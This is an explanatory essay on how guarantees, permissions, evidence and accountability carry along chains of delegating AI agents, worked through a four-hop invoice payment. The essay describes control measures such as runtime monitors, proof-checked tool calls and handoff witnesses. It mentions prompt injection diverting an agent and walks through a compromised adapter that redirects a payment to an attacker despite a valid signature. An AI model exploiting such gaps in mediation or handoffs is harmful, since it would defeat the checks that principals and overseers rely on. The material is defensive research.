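# Transitive guarantees along agent-to-agent delegation chains

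## Delegation chains and guarantees that depend on conditions

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions in other computer systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems that can decide and act by themselves, under limited human supervision, to pursue complex goals. An agent works in a loop in which the model reads the task, requests an operation, reads the result and picks the next step.

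Each such request is a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or fetch something. Searching a mailbox and making a bank transfer are both tool calls. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that an agent's reasoning affects the world only through the calls it issues. Most safeguards are therefore applied to those calls.

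Agents also hand work to other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task and gives out the pieces, and a sub-agent is one that receives a piece. The same program can be both, since a sub-agent may pass on part of its piece. A delegation chain is the sequence of parties from the person who set the task to the agent or tool that finally acts. Each step is a hop, in which a delegator hands work to a delegate. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the chain acts.

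Each party in a delegation chain may come with a guarantee about its own conduct, and each guarantee usually holds only under certain conditions. Working out what the principal can conclude from all the guarantees together is harder than it looks, partly because the principal may not know who is in the chain.

### How a task crosses organisations

Programmers can fix a chain in advance, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes task splitting in present systems as largely hard-coded. A chain between organisations can also form while the task is running. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how this works under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025 and that more than 150 organisations now support.

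The operator of an agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The delegator's software fetches the card, picks a connection method that both sides can use, and sends a message. For anything beyond a quick reply, the delegate opens a task with its own identifier and reports changes in the task's state, such as submitted, working, waiting for input, completed or failed. The output it returns, such as a document, is called an artifact.

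A2A treats the delegate as opaque, so the delegator cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan. The delegate will often reach its tools through a companion standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but A2A does not describe what the delegate calls. A delegator can therefore give work to an agent it has never dealt with and learn nothing about the later hops in the chain. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by AI researchers from around the world, says that deployments across organisations increasingly depend on protocols of this kind, while monitoring tools still mostly sit inside individual systems.

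### An invoice in four hops

Suppose a user at a firm asks assistant A to pay a supplier's invoice. A delegates to B, the firm's procurement agent. B delegates to C, an agent at a payment company, and C calls T, a bank's transfer tool. The chain has four hops across three organisations, and the user sees only the first hop. The user wants a guarantee that no payment C makes for the firm exceeds 5,000 euros and that every such payment goes to an approved supplier.

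This is narrower than it sounds. Splitting a 12,000-euro invoice into three payments of 4,000 euros would satisfy it, and so would paying the same invoice twice.

Each party comes with one assumption and one guarantee:

| Party | Run by | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, assistant | the firm | The invoice that the user attached is the one the supplier sent. | B receives the name, amount and invoice number that the supplier stated. |
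| B, procurement agent | the firm | The firm's list of approved suppliers and their bank accounts is correct. | Every order that B sends is for at most 5,000 euros, payable to an approved supplier. |
| C, payment agent | a payment company | Every order that arrives under the firm's login comes from B. | Every transfer that C requests for the firm matches an order from B, with the same account and the same amount in euros. |
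| T, transfer tool | a bank | The figure in the amount field is in euros, not cents. | Every payment that T makes for C has the amount and the account that C's request intended. |

### Guarantees with conditions attached

Each row of the table is a conditional guarantee that a component will behave in a given way if its assumptions hold. The assumption and the guarantee together form a contract. Engineers have long designed control systems with such contracts, and Xiao and colleagues apply them to language-model agents. In their example, the guarantee is that a customer-service agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit, and the assumption is that a separate policy service supplies valid information about that limit.

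The exact definition has a consequence that is easy to miss. Write $M$ for the set of all runs that a component can produce, $H$ for the runs in which its assumption holds and $G$ for the runs in which its guarantee holds. The component meets its contract if

$$M \subseteq G \cup \overline{H},$$

where $\overline{H}$ is every run outside $H$. In words: in each possible run, either the guarantee holds or the assumption has failed. A component whose assumption fails can do anything at all and still meet its contract. Suppose a fraudster gets an account onto the firm's supplier list, and B orders a payment of 4,900 euros to it. B has kept its contract to the letter, and the money is gone.

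Xiao and colleagues built a monitor that distinguishes failed assumptions from broken guarantees. It follows an agent's tool calls and gives each contract one of three values: the assumption has permanently failed, the assumption still holds but the agent has irreversibly broken the guarantee, or neither has happened so far. The distinction helps whoever has to repair the system, but it is less useful to the user, who wanted the payment to be correct regardless of which part of the contract failed.

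A contract states what a component should do, but someone still has to check that it does. A certificate is a conditional guarantee that someone has checked and issued, along with its evidence and scope. For example, B's certificate might rest on a thousand test invoices, all in euros, run on one version of the underlying model. An agent card is much weaker because it is the operator's own description. Ghumare compares the card's sample requests to product copy.

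Discharging an assumption means showing that it holds, usually because another component guarantees it. T assumes that amounts are in euros, and C guarantees that they are, so C's guarantee discharges T's assumption. If C had sent cents, an order for 4,900 euros would have gone through as 490,000 euros. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for pipelines of agent components, makes this a general condition by requiring every guarantee a component needs to come from the start of the pipeline or from a valid predecessor.

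C's own assumption is harder to discharge. C assumes that every order under the firm's login comes from B, but B's guarantee covers only the orders that B sends. If a second program at the firm or a thief uses the same login, C will accept orders that B never handled. No component in the table guarantees that the login is kept safe, so C's assumption is a residual assumption, meaning that nothing in the chain discharges it and the final guarantee still depends on it. The correctness of the supplier list is another residual assumption.

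The guarantee does not depend on A's row, however. If A garbles the invoice, B still refuses any order above 5,000 euros or to an unlisted supplier. The user might pay the wrong approved supplier, but the guarantee never covered that failure. If all the certificates are sound, the user can conclude that no payment exceeds 5,000 euros and every payment goes to an approved supplier, provided the supplier list is correct and only B can send orders under the firm's login.

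An argument of this shape, with its evidence, belongs to an established kind of document called a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. UK AISI lists three parts of a safety case: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two.

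*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must supply a machine-checkable proof with every tool call, and the call runs only if the proof is correct. In the paper's payment example, a firm's software enters each instruction in a protected register before sending it to the payment provider. A proof can establish that the software does this, given conditions on who can change the register and who can use the payment credentials. A limit on what the provider charges can be guaranteed only if the provider also respects the limit written in each instruction, which no proof about the firm's own software can establish.

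Ciliberto and colleagues label each condition in one or more of four ways: someone has proved it, a named party has taken responsibility for it, some measure such as testing or monitoring reduces the risk that it fails, or the parties have accepted the risk. Only a proof fully discharges a condition, and the proof has premises of its own. A named party's commitment discharges a condition to the extent that somebody has checked that commitment. Testing makes failure less likely, but the condition remains an undischarged assumption, as it does when the parties accept the risk. Most conditions in a commercial chain probably fall under the last three labels. The construction is also developed for one agent under one contract, so it does not settle what happens when that agent hires another.

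### Permission, behaviour, evidence and accountability

So far "guarantee" has meant assurance about behaviour. Three other things travel along a delegation chain, and people often run them together with it.

Permission to act passes down the chain. If B has authority to order payments to every supplier on the list, it can give C authority for this payment alone. The usual rule, called attenuation, is that each agent may pass on only permissions it received. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which starts from contract law's idea of delegation as a transfer of duties, adds options such as an expiry time or a maximum number of hops.

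A valid permission shows the bank that C is allowed to pay, but whether C will pay the right account depends on C's behaviour, which can change after the permission check. The standard example is prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document that the agent reads acts as an instruction and diverts it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) addresses which organisation released a given output and whether the delegating organisation authorised that particular hop. It leaves behaviour out of scope, citing prompt injection.

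Those are questions about evidence, the record of what happened. Parties pass evidence up the chain, if they pass it on at all, and each can record only what it saw. A signed log showing that C asked T for 50,000 euros would be excellent evidence of a breach, but it would have done nothing to prevent it.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Tomašev and colleagues argue it should follow the contracts between the parties. If C's work causes A a loss, A holds B liable under their contract, and B then seeks recourse from C. B answers for the whole task it accepted, so it can be held accountable for a subcontractor's mistake even if it made none itself.

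A bad payment shows why the four need separate treatment. Suppose C sends 4,900 euros to the wrong account. C had permission to make a payment of that size but broke its guarantee, the logs may record the error accurately, and B is accountable to A for it. Fixing one of these does not fix the others. Booth and colleagues likewise list authorisation, delegation of access and logging as separate areas of work. Their proposed project begins inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would initially exclude a payment agent that B found through its card that morning.

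Each of the four may follow a different rule along the chain. For example, permission can shrink at every hop while whoever is at the top remains fully accountable. A chain can also have complete logs without providing any assurance about behaviour.

### What "transitive" would mean

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. For example, "is older than" is transitive, but "is a friend of" is not.

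If A may rely on B, and B may rely on C, it does not follow that A may rely on C. Here, "A may rely on B" means that the people who run A have good grounds to expect B to keep a stated guarantee under stated assumptions. Suppose B's operators tolerate occasional errors by C because B compares the bank statement with its own orders every evening and can recall a wrong transfer until the next morning. A never sees the bank statement and cannot recall a transfer, so B's grounds for relying on C are not available to A.

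A might still be able to rely on B for the whole job, including C's part, depending on what B guarantees. In the table, B's guarantee covers only the orders that B sends, so A cannot use it to conclude anything about the payments without a separate guarantee for C. A may also have no dealings with C. Tomašev and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which A has a contract with B, B has one with C, and B may not want to reveal to A who its supplier is. They propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report, so that A has only to judge how well B checks. They call this "transitive accountability via attestation". The name is accurate because the method provides accountability and a report on work already done, but A needs a further argument for assurance about what C will do next.

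A weaker kind of transitivity is more promising. The separate guarantees may together support a guarantee for the principal that includes every remaining assumption, as the user's conclusion about the invoice does. The list of assumptions can grow with each hop, and some may concern organisations that the principal has never heard of. There are formal rules for when such a guarantee follows for fixed components with exact contracts, but the position is less settled for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agent behaviour, found no general framework for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems from their parts. It lists contracts between agents as an open problem because the same agent can give different outputs from one run to the next.

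## When one certificate can rest on another

In the invoice example, each party first relies on the one above it in the chain. T relies on C to send amounts in euros, and C relies on B to send sound orders. Once T has paid, reports travel back up the chain, and each party then relies on the one below it. These reports are the clearest example of one guarantee resting on another.

### The chaining rule

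B guarantees ($g_1$) that it reports an invoice as paid only if the money has reached the supplier's account. B assumes ($a_1$) that C confirms a payment only if the money has reached that account, and C guarantees exactly this ($g_2$). C in turn assumes ($a_2$) that T answers "completed" only if the money has arrived.

Take any run of B and C together in which $a_2$ holds. C keeps its contract, so $g_2$ holds in that run. Since $g_2$ implies $a_1$, B's assumption holds as well. B keeps its contract, so $g_1$ holds. Every joint run therefore either satisfies $g_1$ or breaks $a_2$, which is the definition of a contract with assumption $a_2$ and guarantee $g_1$:

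$$(a_1 \Rightarrow g_1)\ \wedge\ (a_2 \Rightarrow g_2)\ \wedge\ (g_2 \Rightarrow a_1)\ \Longrightarrow\ (a_2 \Rightarrow g_1).$$

So B guarantees $g_1$ given $a_2$, but only while it works with this C. If B switches to another payment company, someone has to redo the argument.

The derivation treats a joint run as one that fits the descriptions of both components. Abadi and Lamport (1995) state this as "Composition is conjunction" in *Conjoining Specifications*, a paper on proving things about programs that run side by side. The rule greatly reduces what people have to check. If each of four parties can be in a thousand states, the whole chain can be in up to a trillion, but the rule lets people check each party once, by itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives this reduction as the reason to want contracts between agents.

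C must guarantee at least what B assumes. It may guarantee more, for example that the supplier has also acknowledged the money. But if C sends its confirmation as soon as the bank has accepted the transfer, $g_2$ no longer implies $a_1$, because a bank can accept a transfer on Friday and reject it on Monday. The rule then yields no guarantee, even if both certificates are correct.

### What each hop adds

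Most components also have a local assumption that no neighbour can discharge. Number the parties from the top, and let party $i$ guarantee $g_i$ provided that $a_i$ and a local assumption $\ell_i$ both hold. If each $g_{i+1}$ implies $a_i$, and the last party needs only $\ell_n$, repeating the rule from the bottom up gives

$$\ell_1 \wedge \ell_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \ell_n \ \Rightarrow\ g_1.$$

For the payment reports, it works out like this:

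| Certificates the user holds | What the user can conclude | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| A | A shows an invoice as paid only if the money has reached the supplier. | Nobody alters B's messages to A. B's reports are true. |
| A, B | The same | Nobody alters B's messages to A. No two invoices share a number. C's confirmations are true. |
| A, B, C | The same | Nobody alters B's messages to A. No two invoices share a number. The answers C receives really come from the bank. T's answers are true. |
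| A, B, C, T | The same | Nobody alters B's messages to A. No two invoices share a number. The answers C receives really come from the bank. The supplier's bank reports arrivals correctly. |

The headline guarantee in the middle column never changes, so someone who reads only that column learns nothing from the three extra certificates. The last column grows from two assumptions to four, and the final assumption concerns a bank that may have no dealings with the user's firm.

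The longer list is still an improvement, although it assumes more. "B's reports are true" could hold by luck even if somebody had forged the bank's answers. The four assumptions at the bottom don't allow for such luck, but each concerns something specific that someone could check. The firm can check its own messages and invoice numbers, but it probably has to take the rest on trust.

The guarantee is void if any of the four assumptions fails, so it must be possible for all four to hold at once. Suppose B's certificate assumed that every order settles on the day B sends it, and C's assumed that C may hold every payment overnight for fraud checks. No run satisfies both assumptions. The rule would still produce a formally correct contract, but it would guarantee nothing about any run that can occur. Each certificate looks fine alone, so somebody has to check the combined list for such clashes.

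Better engineering can shorten the list but not eliminate it because, as Abadi and Lamport observe, no component behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Their example is a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on an input line but receives a voltage halfway between them.

### Certificates for machines that meet in the field

When one assumption in a plain chain fails, the user has no weaker guarantee to fall back on. Safety engineers have worked on this problem for machines from different makers that connect only once they are in use. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (*WAP*, 2015) describe their answer, the Conditional Safety Certificate, or ConSert.

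The example is a tractor pulling a round baler, which rolls cut hay into bales. The baler's software controls the tractor's speed and steers it along the row of hay. An optional scanner on the front of the tractor measures the row ahead. When a bale reaches its set size, the tractor stops and the baler ejects the bale. One hazard is that the tractor moves off by itself while somebody is standing nearby. The products then on the market worked only for particular pairs of tractor and baler that the makers had analysed together, and there are far too many possible pairs to analyse them all.

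A ConSert consists of guarantees, demands and runtime evidence. A guarantee is a safety requirement that the maker promises the machine will meet. A demand is a safety requirement on some other machine. The maker cannot verify it in advance because nobody yet knows what the farmer will connect. Runtime evidence is any true-or-false check made during use, such as a temperature reading. Schneider and colleagues include it because safe components do not automatically make a safe whole, so some checks have to concern the combination or its surroundings.

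A Boolean condition, built from "and" and "or", joins the demands and the evidence to each guarantee. A machine can offer several levels of guarantee, each with its own condition. In the example, protection against a tractor that starts by itself needs grade d of the farm-machinery safety standard where bystanders are common, and the less strict grade c elsewhere. Write $D_d$ and $D_c$ for the demands that the tractor offer this protection at those grades, and $R$ for evidence, from satellite positioning and a map, that no houses are near. A simplified set of conditions is then:

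- full automation everywhere, if $D_d$
- full automation away from houses, if $D_c \wedge R$
- no automatic steering and no automatic start from standstill, always available

Evaluation starts with the machines that depend on no others. The tractor and the scanner each evaluate their own runtime evidence, determine which guarantees they can give, and pass those up to the baling application at the top. The application compares them with its demands and selects the best level whose condition is true. The location check must itself be safe, which Schneider and colleagues assume for the example.

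C could have a certificate of this kind. C might pay automatically if T guarantees that the bank can recall a transfer within a day, and otherwise only prepare payments for a person to approve. If T's guarantee lapsed, the user would get a slower service that was still guaranteed.

Someone still has to consider the combination as a whole. The makers in the example agree by convention that the application, and therefore its manufacturer, is responsible for the entire combination while it runs. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that safety is a property of the overall system in its setting, and that a tractor has no information about the job it is part of. They therefore want one system to actively organise the cooperation and take responsibility for its safety for as long as it lasts.

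The baler's maker can do this while looking only at direct dependencies because it began with a hazard analysis of the whole baling job and derived its demands from that. In the invoice chain, A's operator would have the same role, and would need to know what each weaker guarantee from B means for the user's money. B's guarantee could summarize everything below it, so A's operator would not need to know about T, but it would need the guarantee to be written in terms that its software could match against a demand.

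That requires an industry to agree on a vocabulary of safety properties, and experts or authorised bodies to check each certificate's argument by hand before anyone relies on it. ConSerts also cover only the variations that their makers foresaw, and their conditions can only be true or false, not probabilistic. The makers of a tractor's brakes can probably list the variations, but it is much less clear that anyone could do so for a language model reading supplier emails.

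### Four conditions for a handover between agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out what must hold when one agent with a contract hands work to another. Each contract lists preconditions, invariants, policies on what the agent may do or spend, and recovery actions. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but an agent may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps.

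A handover from B to C must meet four conditions, and it can fail each of them separately. The simplest is that the interfaces fit, meaning C accepts every type of output B can produce. Suppose B sometimes issues a credit note, which records money the supplier owes the firm, and C accepts only payment orders. C may reject the note, or misread it as an order and pay the supplier instead of collecting the money.

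B's result must also discharge C's preconditions. It may do so with the help of a handoff invariant, a condition on the handover itself:

$$\text{Post}_B \wedge I_h \Rightarrow P_C.$$

Here $\text{Post}_B$ is what B guarantees on finishing, $I_h$ is the handoff invariant and $P_C$ is C's preconditions. Suppose B guarantees that the supplier was on the approved list when B wrote the order, and C requires the supplier to be on the list when C pays. If the order waits over a weekend, the supplier could be removed from the list in the meantime. B's guarantee would still hold but C's precondition would fail, even with every field filled in correctly. A handoff invariant that froze the list until C had paid would prevent this.

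The policies must also be consistent, meaning that B's policy allows nothing that C's policy prohibits. Suppose B may order payments to any approved supplier, but one of them banks in a country where the payment company doesn't send money. An order to pay that supplier complies with B's policy, but C must either refuse it or violate its own policy.

As written, this condition does not exclude actions that C's policy allows and B's prohibits. If the firm forbids sharing supplier bank details with advertisers and the payment company permits it, the handover still meets the condition. For someone delegating work, this seems more worrying than the reverse case, which the condition does cover, so a careful delegator would check for both.

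The last condition is that B's recovery must not break C's preconditions. Suppose C's replies are late and B recovers by resending the order under a new number. B has repaired its soft violation and is back within its contract. But C assumes that each order arrives under only one number, so it treats the second message as a new order and pays the invoice twice. This failure is easy to miss because a test of B alone would record a successful recovery.

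These four conditions are enough for the deterministic result, in which contracts either hold or do not. Bhardwaj and colleagues add a fifth condition, about independence, only when they combine probabilities.

Their definition of a certificate includes a scope: the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents under which it was obtained. The certificate doesn't apply outside that scope, which effectively adds another residual assumption for each party. If the payment company upgrades C's model overnight, C's certificate and the conclusion about the whole chain both stop applying, even though nobody at the firm has changed anything.

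### When two agents rely on each other

ConSerts arrange machines in a hierarchy, so no machine's guarantee can end up resting on itself. Agents that call each other back lack this protection. Suppose that, before paying, C asks B whether the order is final. C guarantees to reserve the money once B has marked the order final, and B guarantees to mark the order final once C has reserved the money. Both agents wait forever, and neither breaks its contract. Yet each guarantee discharges the other's assumption, so the two contracts together would seem to guarantee, with no assumptions left over, that the order will become final and the money will be reserved.

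Abadi and Lamport give the smallest version of the problem. Two programs share the variables $c$ and $d$, which both start at 0. One program keeps copying $d$ into $c$, and the other keeps copying $c$ into $d$. The same pair of programs meets two pairs of contracts:

| Program that sets $c$ | Program that sets $d$ | Circular conclusion | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ is always 0, if $d$ is always 0 | $d$ is always 0, if $c$ is always 0 | Both are always 0 | True |
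| $c$ is eventually 1, if $d$ is eventually 1 | $d$ is eventually 1, if $c$ is eventually 1 | Both are eventually 1 | False, since both stay at 0 |

The argument has the same form in each row, so form alone cannot make it valid. "Always 0" can fail only at a particular instant. Whichever program failed first would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which would violate its contract. "Eventually 1" fails only if the 1 never comes, so there is no first moment at which either program breaks its guarantee. Computer scientists call an "always" property a safety property, and a requirement that something eventually happens a liveness property.

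Even for safety properties, the definition of a contract from the invoice example is too weak. It applies to a run as a whole, so a component that breaks its guarantee at noon still meets its contract if its assumption fails at one o'clock. Suppose $c$ changes to 1 at noon and $d$ does the same an hour later. Each program's assumption fails at some point in the run, so both programs meet their contracts, but the conclusion that both variables stay at 0 is false. Abadi and Lamport replaced this definition with a stronger one, in which the guarantee must stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. Under that definition, neither $c$ nor $d$ can change first, and they cannot both change at the same step.

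The idea goes back to *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981), which describes each process in a network by a pair of assertions and lets processes communicate only through messages. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) proves safety properties by induction on the number of messages. Suppose B and C have both kept their guarantees through the first $n$ messages, and one of them sends the next. Its assumption has held so far, so its contract obliges it to keep its guarantee for this message too. The same step covers every later message. The argument isn't circular, because each guarantee depends only on what the other party has already done.

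Abadi and Plotkin, in *A Logical View of Composition*, add that the two guarantees must constrain separate processes. Suppose B and C can both edit one shared order record, and each guarantees that the amount never rises, provided the amount never rises. Both contracts are trivially true, so they restrain neither agent. If B alone can write one amount and C alone can write another, the circular argument works. Their general rule also allows for an assumption about the outside world that neither process discharges. That assumption stays attached to the joint conclusion, so a circle of agents within a longer chain passes its undischarged assumptions upward like any other component.

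Guarantees that something will happen need a different kind of proof. Misra and colleagues used methods like those for proving that a program terminates, which typically find a quantity that shrinks at every step and cannot shrink forever. In practice, a deadline may be simpler. "C pays or returns the order by Friday" is a safety property because it can fail only at a definite moment, and it would end the standoff between B and C.

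*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies circular contracts to learning agents. Each agent may assume that all the others meet their safety obligations, while it meets its own. A filter called a shield limits each agent to permitted actions, so the safety argument does not depend on what the agent has learned.

Language-model agents probably need something similar. Testing B on a thousand invoices can show how often it kept its guarantee, but the induction requires B to keep it at every step until C has failed. The monitor by Xiao and colleagues would at least flag an agent that breaks its guarantee while its assumption still holds. Preventing the breach requires checking each action before it happens.

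### From a kept contract to a safe payment

The proof-checking program by Ciliberto and colleagues, called the Airlock, does this for every tool call. They prove that the contract's conditions then hold at every instant, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits, and even if the agent is hostile. The result has four premises:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The models of the tools cover everything that can happen to the contract's records during a call.
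- The contract starts in a state that meets its conditions, and the Airlock's own control routine keeps it there.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

This theorem is about the contract's records. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a payment can be within budget according to the records while the service has charged extra fees that nobody recorded. They therefore add two premises. Fidelity means that the records remain a valid description of the world. Adequacy means that any world that compliant records describe is in fact safe:

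$$\text{describes}(s, w) \wedge \text{compliant}(s) \Rightarrow \text{safe}(w),$$

where $s$ is the state of the records and $w$ is the state of the world.

Fidelity depends on what a record claims. "The hotel issued a confirmation" stays true after a cancellation, but "the hotel is holding a room" becomes false even if nobody has edited the entry. Adequacy fails when the contract leaves out something the parties care about. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. The 5,000-euro limit has the same weakness, since someone can comply with it by splitting a larger invoice.

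For the guarantee to hold regardless of which agent is running, the agent must also have no way to affect the records or the world except through the Airlock. If C's agent had the bank password, it could pay without submitting any proof.

For a budget $L$ spread over several payments, the argument from records to money is a chain of inequalities:

$$\sum_j a_j \ \le\ \sum_j u_j \ \le\ \sum_j r_j \ \le\ L.$$

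Here $a_j$ is the amount the provider charges for payment $j$, $u_j$ is the limit in the instruction it received, and $r_j$ is the amount set aside for the payment in the records. The Airlock enforces the last inequality. The middle one depends on the protected register of instructions, and the first depends on the provider respecting the limits it receives.

A user might reasonably object that this only moves the difficulty from the agent to a set of assumptions about services. Ciliberto and colleagues respond by proposing capability modules, so that nobody has to assemble those assumptions from scratch for each contract. A module packages tools with models of what they do, proved guarantees and the conditions on which those guarantees rest. For example, whoever builds a payment module proves once that it registers instructions before sending them, and other contracts can reuse the proof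 under the same conditions.

Combining modules requires a compatibility check. Each module comes with a description of what can happen while it is idle, and running one module must not cause changes in another that this description excludes. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel. This is harmless if the payment module's description allows late charges, but it invalidates the combined argument if the description rules out any activity between calls. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if the check succeeds, the modules' separate guarantees together ensure that the models still cover everything the combined tools do and that the records still describe the world while those tools run.

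This answers much of the objection, but somebody must still check compatibility for each new contract's particular combination of modules, since two modules that each work alone may interfere. They must also establish adequacy for the contract as a whole. If a firm uses two payment providers under one budget, a proof about each module can establish that its spending stays within its own recorded amount, but only the contract can require the two amounts to add up to no more than the budget. The theorem also assumes that the modules describe separate resources, so two agents drawing on the same account would need a further argument.

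The modules record which guarantee depends on which condition, but they do not shorten the list of residual assumptions. If a payment provider changes the rules on who may submit instructions, the firm can trace every contract that relied on the old rules, provided it hears about the change.

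## What is lost when a request is handed on

The chaining rule and the Airlock concern what a party does with the request it receives. Neither can establish that this is still the request the user made. For example, C guarantees that its transfers match B's orders. C can keep that guarantee and still pay an invoice the user wanted to hold back, if the instruction to hold it was lost before the request reached C.

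Some of the information sent with a request fits into fields, such as a spending limit, the source of an account number, an approval or an expiry date. Software can compare these fields before and after a handoff. The rest of the information is in the request's wording, which is much harder to check.

### Four ways to lose a fact

Zheng and Yang, in *CONTINUITY*, study handoffs between security controls, for example from a program that approves an action to one that translates it into a bank's format. They distinguish four ways in which a fact can fail to survive:

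- Omission, which they call truncation. B copies an account number out of an email, and its order to C does not mention where the number came from.
- Widening, or amplification. B has authority to pay one invoice, and its order tells C to settle everything the firm owes that supplier.
- Reuse, or rebinding. A manager approved invoice 44, and B attaches the approval to invoice 45.
- Staleness. The manager withdrew the approval on Monday, and C pays on Tuesday. Using a single-use permit twice also counts.

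A search for empty fields would catch only omissions, since a widened, reused or stale request can look complete. An agent can widen a request without any attacker involved, just by summarising "pay the invoice" as "settle the account". Under Zheng and Yang's rules, nothing an agent writes in its own words grants authority.

### A valid signature on the wrong account

Having every party sign what it passes on is not enough to prevent all this, as a small example from Zheng and Yang shows. A gateway, which checks actions against policy, approves a transfer of 5,000 to "merchant 9" based on a verified invoice. "Merchant 9" is an alias, so an adapter has to replace it with a bank account before the bank can act. The adapter is compromised, so it fills in an attacker's account and signs the result.

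The signature is valid because the adapter did produce this order. The order also passes a check against a list of permitted tools, since it is still a transfer. A permit for this exact action does not help if the issuer grants it after the adapter has run, because the permit then authorizes a transfer to the attacker's account. Nobody has checked whether that account belongs to merchant 9.

Forbidding all changes would stop the attack, but it would also stop every legitimate payment that needs a lookup. Zheng and Yang instead require a witness for each change. Here the witness is a statement, signed by a trusted directory, that this alias stands for this account. It names the task, the component making the change and an expiry time, and it includes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the value before and after. A verifier that is independent of the adapter then checks

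$$M_{\text{alias}}(v_{\text{in}}, v_{\text{out}}, w) = \text{true},$$

where $v_{\text{in}}$ is the alias, $v_{\text{out}}$ is the account, $w$ is the witness and $M_{\text{alias}}$ is the rule for a correct lookup. The adapter cannot forge the directory's signature, so the attack fails.

The verifier must now trust the directory instead of the adapter. If somebody tampers with the directory's entry for merchant 9, the verifier will accept the attacker's account, and all the signatures will still be valid. The guarantee in the invoice example had the same weakness, since it assumed the supplier list was correct.

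The system treats facts about sources similarly. The amount on an invoice comes from outside the firm, so an attacker may have written it, but no one can pay the invoice without using it. The system therefore requires a release, a signed credential that lets one value from one document fill one field of one task, within a stated range. If there is no release, the system refers the payment for review.

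A permit must also cover every field that affects the outcome. Zheng and Yang prove that unless both the approval and the final permit fix such a field, whoever controls the order in between can change it. For example, a permit that covers the account and the number 4,900 but not the currency would fit a payment of either 4,900 pounds or 4,900 euros.

### When a later decision needs the missing field

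Suppose a manager's approval for a payment expires on 30 June, and B leaves out that date when it orders C to pay. On 3 July, C should refuse the order, but it cannot distinguish it from an otherwise identical one whose approval runs until the end of July, which it should pay.

The truncation theorem generalises this. Write $E$ for a request with all its fields, $q(E)$ for what is left after the handoff, and $D(E)$ for the correct decision. If $D$ depends on a field $f$, there are two requests $E$ and $E'$ that differ only in $f$ but call for different decisions. If the handoff drops $f$, then

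$$q(E) = q(E') \quad \text{but} \quad D(E) \neq D(E').$$

A party that sees only $q(E)$ and follows a fixed rule must treat the two requests alike, so it gets one of them wrong. It has to refuse both, recover the field from a source it can authenticate, or risk an error.

The theorem applies to the most capable model as much as to a ten-line script, because neither has the necessary information. The theorem does not show how often the error will happen. If nearly all approvals last a year, C will nearly always be right to pay, but cannot guarantee it.

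C also has to know that something is missing before it can refuse. If the order form has no space for an expiry date, C has no reason to suspect that there was one. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand which fields every order must contain.

### Seven conditions for a whole chain

Zheng and Yang prove that if seven conditions all hold, every protected action has a complete, checkable justification leading back to an authorised request. This is true even if an attacker controls the language model, provided nobody can forge a signature or produce two messages with the same digest.

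| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Authenticated origin | The chain starts from a request and a grant of authority, both signed by issuers that the system recognises. |
| Compatible contracts | The start of the chain or an earlier party guarantees whatever each party assumes. |
| Continuity | Each security-critical field stays the same, or a witness justifies the change. |
| No widening | Nobody gains authority without a separate grant, and outside data needs a release before it can fill a protected field. |
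| Exact binding | The permit covers exactly the action that the final tool carries out. |
| Freshness | Immediately before acting, the final check confirms that the permit is current, unused and not withdrawn. |
| Complete mediation | Every route to a protected effect passes through such a check. |

Complete mediation is probably the hardest of these for a chain that crosses organisations. A single unguarded route voids the result, however good the other checks are. The firm can list the ways its own software can move money, but it can't do this for the payment company, which might also pay by card or through a second bank. Under A2A, the firm can't see which tools C has.

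Authenticated origin and freshness are difficult for more ordinary reasons: the bank would have to know whose signatures count at the firm and learn quickly when a manager withdraws an approval. Zheng and Yang note that organisations may need shared ways to discover issuers and publish revocations. Their prototype stores its list of trusted parties locally.

To test the prototype, they wrote 32 classes of fault, such as a dropped source label or a replayed permit, and made 20 variants of each in four domains: email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents. Across these 2,560 attack instances, the full system allowed no harmful effects. The strongest of six incomplete configurations allowed them in 65.6%. It combined a policy check at the gateway with a permit for the exact final action but did not check what happened between the two, the gap that the alias attack exploits.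 The full system also completed all 700 legitimate tasks, each of which included a genuine alias lookup, and referred all 200 ambiguous tasks for review.

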